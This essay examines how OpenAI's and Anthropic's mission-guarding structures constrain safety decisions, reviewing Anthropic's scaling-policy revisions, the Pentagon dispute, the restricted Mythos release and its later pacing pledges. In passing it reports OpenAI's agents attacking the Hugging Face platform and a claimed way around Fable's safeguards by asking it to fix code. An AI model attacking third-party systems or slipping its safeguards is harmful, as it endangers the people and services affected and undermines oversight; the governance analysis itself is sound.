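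Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, went to court and accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a founding agreement among the three of them. Gioino reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them, but that a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The attorneys general therefore remain the most important outside check on OpenAI. Fried told Gioino that if investors dislike the structure when OpenAI tries to list its shares, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to relax their conditions.

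### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mission controller | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Its stake in the company | 26% when the structure began | None |
| Directors it chooses | All | Three alone, and probably a fourth with a committee's consent |
| Overlap with the company's board | Nearly complete | None |
| Directors' duty on safety matters | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission, stockholders' money and the people affected |
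| Direct power to stop a release | Yes, through the safety committee | No |
| Outside enforcers | Two attorneys general | The company and some long-standing stockholders |

OpenAI's controller has more formal power than Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter think this makes OpenAI the riskier investment, especially since others can override Anthropic's trustees.

But OpenAI's Foundation has more reason than Anthropic's trustees not to use its power. A controller with 26% of the shares bears $2.3 billion of the $9 billion that investors lose on average from the six-month delay, money it could have given to causes its directors care about. Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing, and they would not be overruling themselves.

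Combining Anthropic's separate, disinterested trustees with OpenAI's power to halt a release would probably constrain a company more than either arrangement does now. Investors might well demand a lower share price, and the trustees would need their own technical staff to use the veto sensibly.

### Can a mission controller do too much?

Fried and Reiter argue that the people in charge of the mission may do too much as well as too little. Critics of these structures usually expect too little, because investors, founders and staff all want growth. But those in charge of the mission don't answer to investors, and no company can pay them according to how much they benefit humanity, so little stops them from acting rashly. At worst, they hurt investors and also set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

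Fried and Reiter find that at both companies whose investors had no override, the directors harmed investors and set back their own aims. Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever money and made permanent the sales they had wanted to end. OpenAI's directors nearly destroyed their investors' stakes, and afterwards Altman still ran the company while most of those directors and several safety-minded researchers had left. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to appoint directors to guard a mission unless investors have an override like Anthropic's. The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes.

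Two crises are very little evidence. Ben & Jerry's operated under its independent directors for about 25 years, and OpenAI's for-profit arm has had its nonprofit controller for nearly eight, so the combined rate is about one crisis every 16 or 17 years. At that rate, Anthropic would have had roughly a four-in-five chance of avoiding a crisis from 2023 to the end of 2026. Its quiet record so far is therefore almost no evidence of whether the override works. Fried and Reiter say they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, though they are confident that the override makes one less likely.

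The choice of cases is also open to dispute. Ben & Jerry's is a poor model for a trust that elects directors with full powers. Unilever was its single owner and had negotiated the arrangement itself, and the Ben & Jerry's board never controlled the company's money or staff. The board could announce decisions but not carry them out, which is much of the reason its plan failed.

Reuters might also belong on the list. When the news agency went public in 1984, it gave a special share to a separate company whose directors must protect the agency's independence and freedom from bias, and who can outvote other stockholders to do so. The share still exists at the agency's successor, Thomson Reuters. Fried and Reiter could answer that accurate news is good for business, so the conflict with profit is mild. But then whether a company makes the list depends on a judgement about how strong the conflict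 has to be, and a slightly wider definition would add a case that has lasted more than 40 years.

It is even harder to say what would have happened without the guardians. Unilever might have closed the Waterbury plant in 2008. Some safety-minded staff would probably have left OpenAI anyway, as Anthropic's founders did years before the board dismissed the chief executive. Fried and Reiter doubt that ordinary directors would have caused either crisis, but ordinary boards dismiss chief executives too. OpenAI's board might have succeeded if it had briefed Microsoft, published its evidence and lined up a successor the staff trusted. In that case, the lesson of 2023 would be the need to prepare before a dismissal, and investors' power to remove the directors would not have helped.

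Both boards also lost to the people who controlled the staff, the money or the contracts, although Fried and Reiter treat the boards as answerable to nobody. OpenAI's directors gave way within five days even though nobody had a legal right to remove them. Magnum removed the Ben & Jerry's directors by changing the bylaws, which the directors dispute was legal. The same events therefore support the older worry that mission controllers are too weak. An Anthropic trustee could reasonably conclude that trustees should secure the employees' support first, before any confrontation.

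Fried and Reiter also argue that if only one or two AI companies have wise and well-prepared trustees, competitors will take up whatever those companies turn down. In the six-month example, a competitor might release an equally dangerous model in the second month. The delay would still cost Anthropic's investors about $10 billion but would prevent much less harm.

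## How Anthropic has acted when safety had a cost

A cautious company faces several pressures that no charter removes. Competitors take the business it declines, and in Anthropic's case, staff and suppliers also have a lot of money at stake in how fast the company moves.

### Staff, suppliers and rivals

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If that figure leaves out the founders, the average employee has about $44 million, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost the staff $23 billion. Employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the company's later actions.

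A workforce can defeat a board by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold a model back for a few months of tests, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". NPR reports that dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the voting stockholders. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards that majority, they could dissolve the Trust without anyone else's votes, but any one of them could block it.

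Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out that Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the prospectus in thezvi lists planned cloud spending of $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, which Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage". The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) expected Microsoft and Nvidia to invest more than $15 billion between them, just after Anthropic had committed tens of billions to Microsoft's cloud.

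One delayed model costs these companies little as suppliers because Anthropic's bills are fixed. They would lose more if Anthropic became permanently slower and needed less computing in its next contract. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, but both companies could offer scarce chips to another developer first.

Customers can also leave quickly. More than 80% of revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025 and that many of the largest customers have no long-term contract. During the delay in the six-month example, Anthropic would probably be selling models that many customers were ready to replace.

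### The argument that profit wins in the end

Several legal scholars think such pressures will defeat almost any governance structure. Fried and Reiter collect these scholars' arguments, though they themselves worry more about trustees doing too much. Tallarita wrote in the Harvard Business Review in 2023 that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs so much cash. A 2025 working paper by Gad Weiss describes how venture funds that invest in stages, large technology partners and a founder the company depends on can each lead a company to set safety aside.

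*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, also cites employees who own stock, whom it calls "superstakeholders", and concludes that a drift towards profit may be "inevitable". Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir consider the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic", because these directors typically lack the backing of shareholders or money.

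Anthropic has escaped some of this pressure. It had spent little of the money it raised before the listing, and the listing was to bring in about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times. Investors therefore cannot easily threaten to withhold the next round of funding. Ordinary stockholders also cannot remove the directors the Trust elects. But the arguments about founders and staff apply in full, and the listing made both groups richer.

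The theory that drift is inevitable is hard to test without a deadline, because a company that has kept its promises so far may still break them. A more specific version would predict that Anthropic loosens its promises just as they become a burden.

Dario Amodei replies that safety also attracts customers and staff. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told Fortune that businesses want models they can control and understand. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

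Staff can push for caution as well as for profit. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* presents this as a response to Coxon, but Amodei gave other reasons, including an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

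But recruits can reward a company only for what they can see. A published safety policy may attract an applicant who has no way of knowing whether the company tested its last model for two months or six.

### The first Claude, before the Trust existed

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a start-up of about 50 people, finished training the first Claude. Amodei decided to keep testing it instead of releasing it, and about three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months and that Anthropic was unsure of the model's safety. He said the company also did not want to start a race, but one started anyway.

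The Trust could not have influenced this decision, because Anthropic created it in 2023. The case is therefore the best evidence of how the founders act on their own. It is imperfect evidence, because nobody at Anthropic knew in the summer of 2022 how successful a chatbot would be. The founders accepted a risk of losing the lead, which is easier than giving up a known $10 billion.

### Relaxing the promise to pause

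In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing not to release a model it found too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. According to itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, employees told one critic that the policy "binds them to a mast". The post also notes that the original policy only implied a duty to pause, and that Anthropic reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

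Anthropic then loosened the policy in stages. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the tests that would warn that a model was approaching it, before releasing a model under the third. It released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it had not fully kept this promise. Anthropic answered that its 2024 revision had replaced the promise.

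Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, removed the central commitment. Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has already gone ahead. It argued that holding back regardless of what competitors do would not make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and joined Anthropic after it had made the original commitments, considers the specific commitments a mistake and prefers goals. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he is glad it admitted this openly.

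Anthropic's argument has some merit, because stopping alone prevents less harm when others continue. But any developer can nearly always make the same argument by pointing to a competitor. Anthropic's first policy also helped persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and lawmakers in California and New York later put the idea into law. Competitors could also follow Anthropic in withdrawing the promise.

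In this case Anthropic dropped a restriction on itself and kept its freedom to earn money. Public accounts attribute the decision to the company and mention no objection from the trustees. The three trustees at the time had been entitled to elect a majority of the board for more than a year but had not done so. They could have tried to fill the remaining seats with opponents of the change. Either they accepted Anthropic's reasoning or they did not think the change was worth contesting.

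The new policy may have given the Trust a power that its share does not. In a second thezvi post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz lists the chief executive, the board and the Trust among those who can veto big advances in capabilities. If the veto works as he describes, the trustees can stop a dangerous model without first replacing directors. But Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so it could remove the veto just when the trustees wanted to use it.

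This is the strongest evidence for the drift argument, because Anthropic cited competition as its reason for weakening a rule that was supposed to hold despite competition. itbb also notes that Anthropic took each step at a higher valuation, but that proves little, since its valuation rose so steadily that almost everything it did after 2023 happened at a higher one.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

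In the same month, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without restrictions, ruling out its use in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. After Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the government gave Anthropic a deadline to accept its terms, and the company rejected them, according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security.

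Anthropic sued over the designation. On 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled it unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But the government had made a parallel designation under a different law, and a federal appeals court upheld that one 2–1 on 25 September. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

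The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This is awkward for any developer with a safety mission, because a safety promise is more believable when the developer can restrict a model after selling it.

Anthropic gave up defence business and the government's goodwill. Fortune (2026) reported that the department announced in June that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", which allowed it to use other suppliers. But the dispute did not frighten investors much, since Anthropic's share price more than doubled between its February and May funding rounds.

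Sarah Kreps of Cornell questions how well Anthropic's defence work fits its mission. Since November 2024, Anthropic has supplied Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, whose software the military uses for targeting. The company turned down two uses of Claude but not military work as a whole.

The published accounts describe this as a decision by Amodei and the company, and none reports that the Trust played any part. PBC status may have made the decision easier, because directors could cite the public interest. An ordinary board could perhaps have made the same decision by arguing that customers and staff would dislike the Pentagon's terms.

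### The restricted release of Mythos

The closest real case to the six-month example is Claude Mythos, a finished model that Anthropic held back. Internal tests showed it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. In April 2026, as thezvi's *AI #163* describes, Anthropic announced that it would restrict access and gave the model to cybersecurity companies through Project Glasswing so that they could repair software first. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against dangerous uses in hacking, biology and chemistry. The original Mythos stayed restricted to selected partners.

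Amodei later said that the delay had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Losing part of a lead is costly in a business where new models bring in most of the revenue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says the delay lasted about four months, from February to June.

A conventional board might have delayed Mythos too. If criminals had used it to break into hospitals and banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits, angry customers and probably government action, so the company would have borne much of the harm. Anthropic could also afford to wait, because its annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion since the start of the year. An unauthorised group still got around the restriction on the day of the announcement, through a contractor at an outside vendor, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise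 It Could Afford*.

Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, made what appears to be the only public claim that the Trust mattered to any of these decisions. He told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders had "helped them delay the release of Mythos", but that Anthropic felt at the time that it was "leading the pack". Gadinis is an outside observer, and he does not claim that the trustees changed anyone's mind.

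Three days after Fable 5 was released, the government used export controls to shut down both it and Mythos 5. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, and the officials complained that Amodei did not take it seriously enough. Amodei had explained why he saw no need to withdraw the model. Mowshowitz largely sided with him, because the supposed trick was to ask Fable to fix a piece of code, and older models could easily find the same weaknesses. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis.

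The government imposed this halt, so it is not evidence of whether Anthropic is willing to restrain itself. But the halt does not fit well with Weiss's argument about technology partners. Amazon was a major shareholder and supplier, and its report led to a shutdown that cost Anthropic money.

### What Anthropic will do alone

Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that pacing AI development is "not something they will do on their own", apart from giving outside evaluators access. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) supports this reading. It proposes three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own, which is to give evaluators such as the nonprofit METR the same access as employees. The other two depend on other companies and governments. But Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety work might make its models improve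 more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak.

On the day of the listing, Amodei said, without any such condition, that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He also said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

The two positions can be consistent, because a company can test each of its own models for as long as it likes and still believe that only governments can slow the whole industry. But the pledge is hard to reconcile with version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which allows Anthropic to go ahead with a potentially unsafe model because a competitor already has. The pledge requires Anthropic to wait until it is confident, whatever competitors do.

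Taken literally, Amodei's speech on 19 November restored roughly what Anthropic had given up in February. He did not say how much confidence is enough or who decides, and a speech is easier to forget than a written policy. The trustees could give the speech practical effect by asking prospective directors whether they would hold him to it.

Eleven days later, Amodei announced steps Anthropic was taking alone. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers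 are rarely more than a few months apart.

Mowshowitz's reading was therefore somewhat too pessimistic, but the numbers suggest how limited Anthropic's restraint is. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, and Anthropic's own 14 days are about a sixth to a quarter of that. He also told CNBC that Anthropic used to drive at 60 miles an hour and could now drive at 200, but was choosing 90, which is still 50% faster than before.

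The training delay is imperfect evidence of sacrifice. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the prospectus described the delay as a way to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and other intellectual property from theft. Any company would want to protect its most valuable asset, although Amodei said the time would also go into making the model safer.

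Outsiders also cannot check the delay, as the blog Tech Trenches points out, because only Anthropic knew the original start date. Meanwhile, new models came out on 9 November, ten days before the listing. The blog's author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's evaluators could largely answer the objection if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and report on it.

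### The trustees' silence

The trustees have elected directors, chosen their own successors, advised Anthropic's leaders and commented on its public benefit report. But there appears to be no public record of the Trust objecting to a decision, removing a director or making management change its plans.

Anthropic's defenders and critics rarely argue about the Trust's decisions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises a list from each side, and neither includes a decision by the trustees. After Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's draft AI bill, Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including the Mythos delay, the Pentagon dispute, strict filtering of biological content and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list of the company's failings included version 3 of the scaling policy and $500 billion in computing deals.

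Trustees might influence a company without leaving any public record of it. They often attend board meetings, so they can raise a concern before anyone votes, and a chief executive who expects them to object may drop a plan without proposing it. Neither side gains from telling reporters. Unilever and the directors of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private for about two decades. But there would also be no public record if trustees approved everything or management ignored them.

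To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose influential trustees would have had a 10% chance of quarrelling publicly with management by now, and passive trustees a 2% chance. The chance of no public quarrel is then 90% if the trustees are influential and 98% if they are passive. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance that the trustees are influential only slightly, from 50% to 48%.

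### The founders or the structure?

All these cases have the same problem. The founders wanted to make the choices that Anthropic made, so its record reveals their preferences much more clearly than the Trust's power. The first Claude shows that they would sometimes accept a costly delay without any trustees. Outsiders can learn about the Trust only when founders and trustees disagree:

| Founders want to | Trustees want to | Anthropic | What outsiders can infer |
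|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | Waits | Little about the Trust, as with Mythos if Gadinis is right |
| Release | Release | Releases | Little about the Trust's power, but something about its judgement |
| Release | Wait | Waits | The Trust constrained the founders |
| Release | Wait | Releases | The Trust was too weak or gave way |

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI does not solve the problem. OpenAI also paused some training in 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, and in September it stopped the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, according to Dagens PS. The two companies have different structures but became more cautious within a few months of each other, so shared incidents and public alarm probably mattered more than either structure. Both also have a mission controller, so comparing them does not show what an ordinary company would have done.

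The structure may have helped without the trustees doing anything, by letting the founders act on their preferences. If investors had elected the whole board, they might have stopped the founders from delaying Mythos or defying the Pentagon, but no investor is known to have tried. If large stockholders campaigned to reverse a safety delay and failed, that would be good evidence that the structure protects cautious founders, though it would not show that anything restrains reckless ones.

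Gadinis's remark about leading the pack suggests that founders and trustees are most likely to disagree when the company is behind. Anthropic held Mythos back while it was ahead of its competitors. In September 2026, under pressure from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic explained that the call concerned future models able to fully automate AI research, and nothing suggests that Opus 5.5 was too dangerous to release. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern. A more revealing test would come if Anthropic were behind, had a risky model ready and could regain the lead by releasing it.

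The founders' departure would be another test, because new managers might not share their views, but it could be decades away. Anthropic could provide evidence sooner by asking the trustees to record their opinion at each veto point before they hear management's, and publishing both opinions a year later. Outsiders could then see how often the two differed and whose opinion prevailed.
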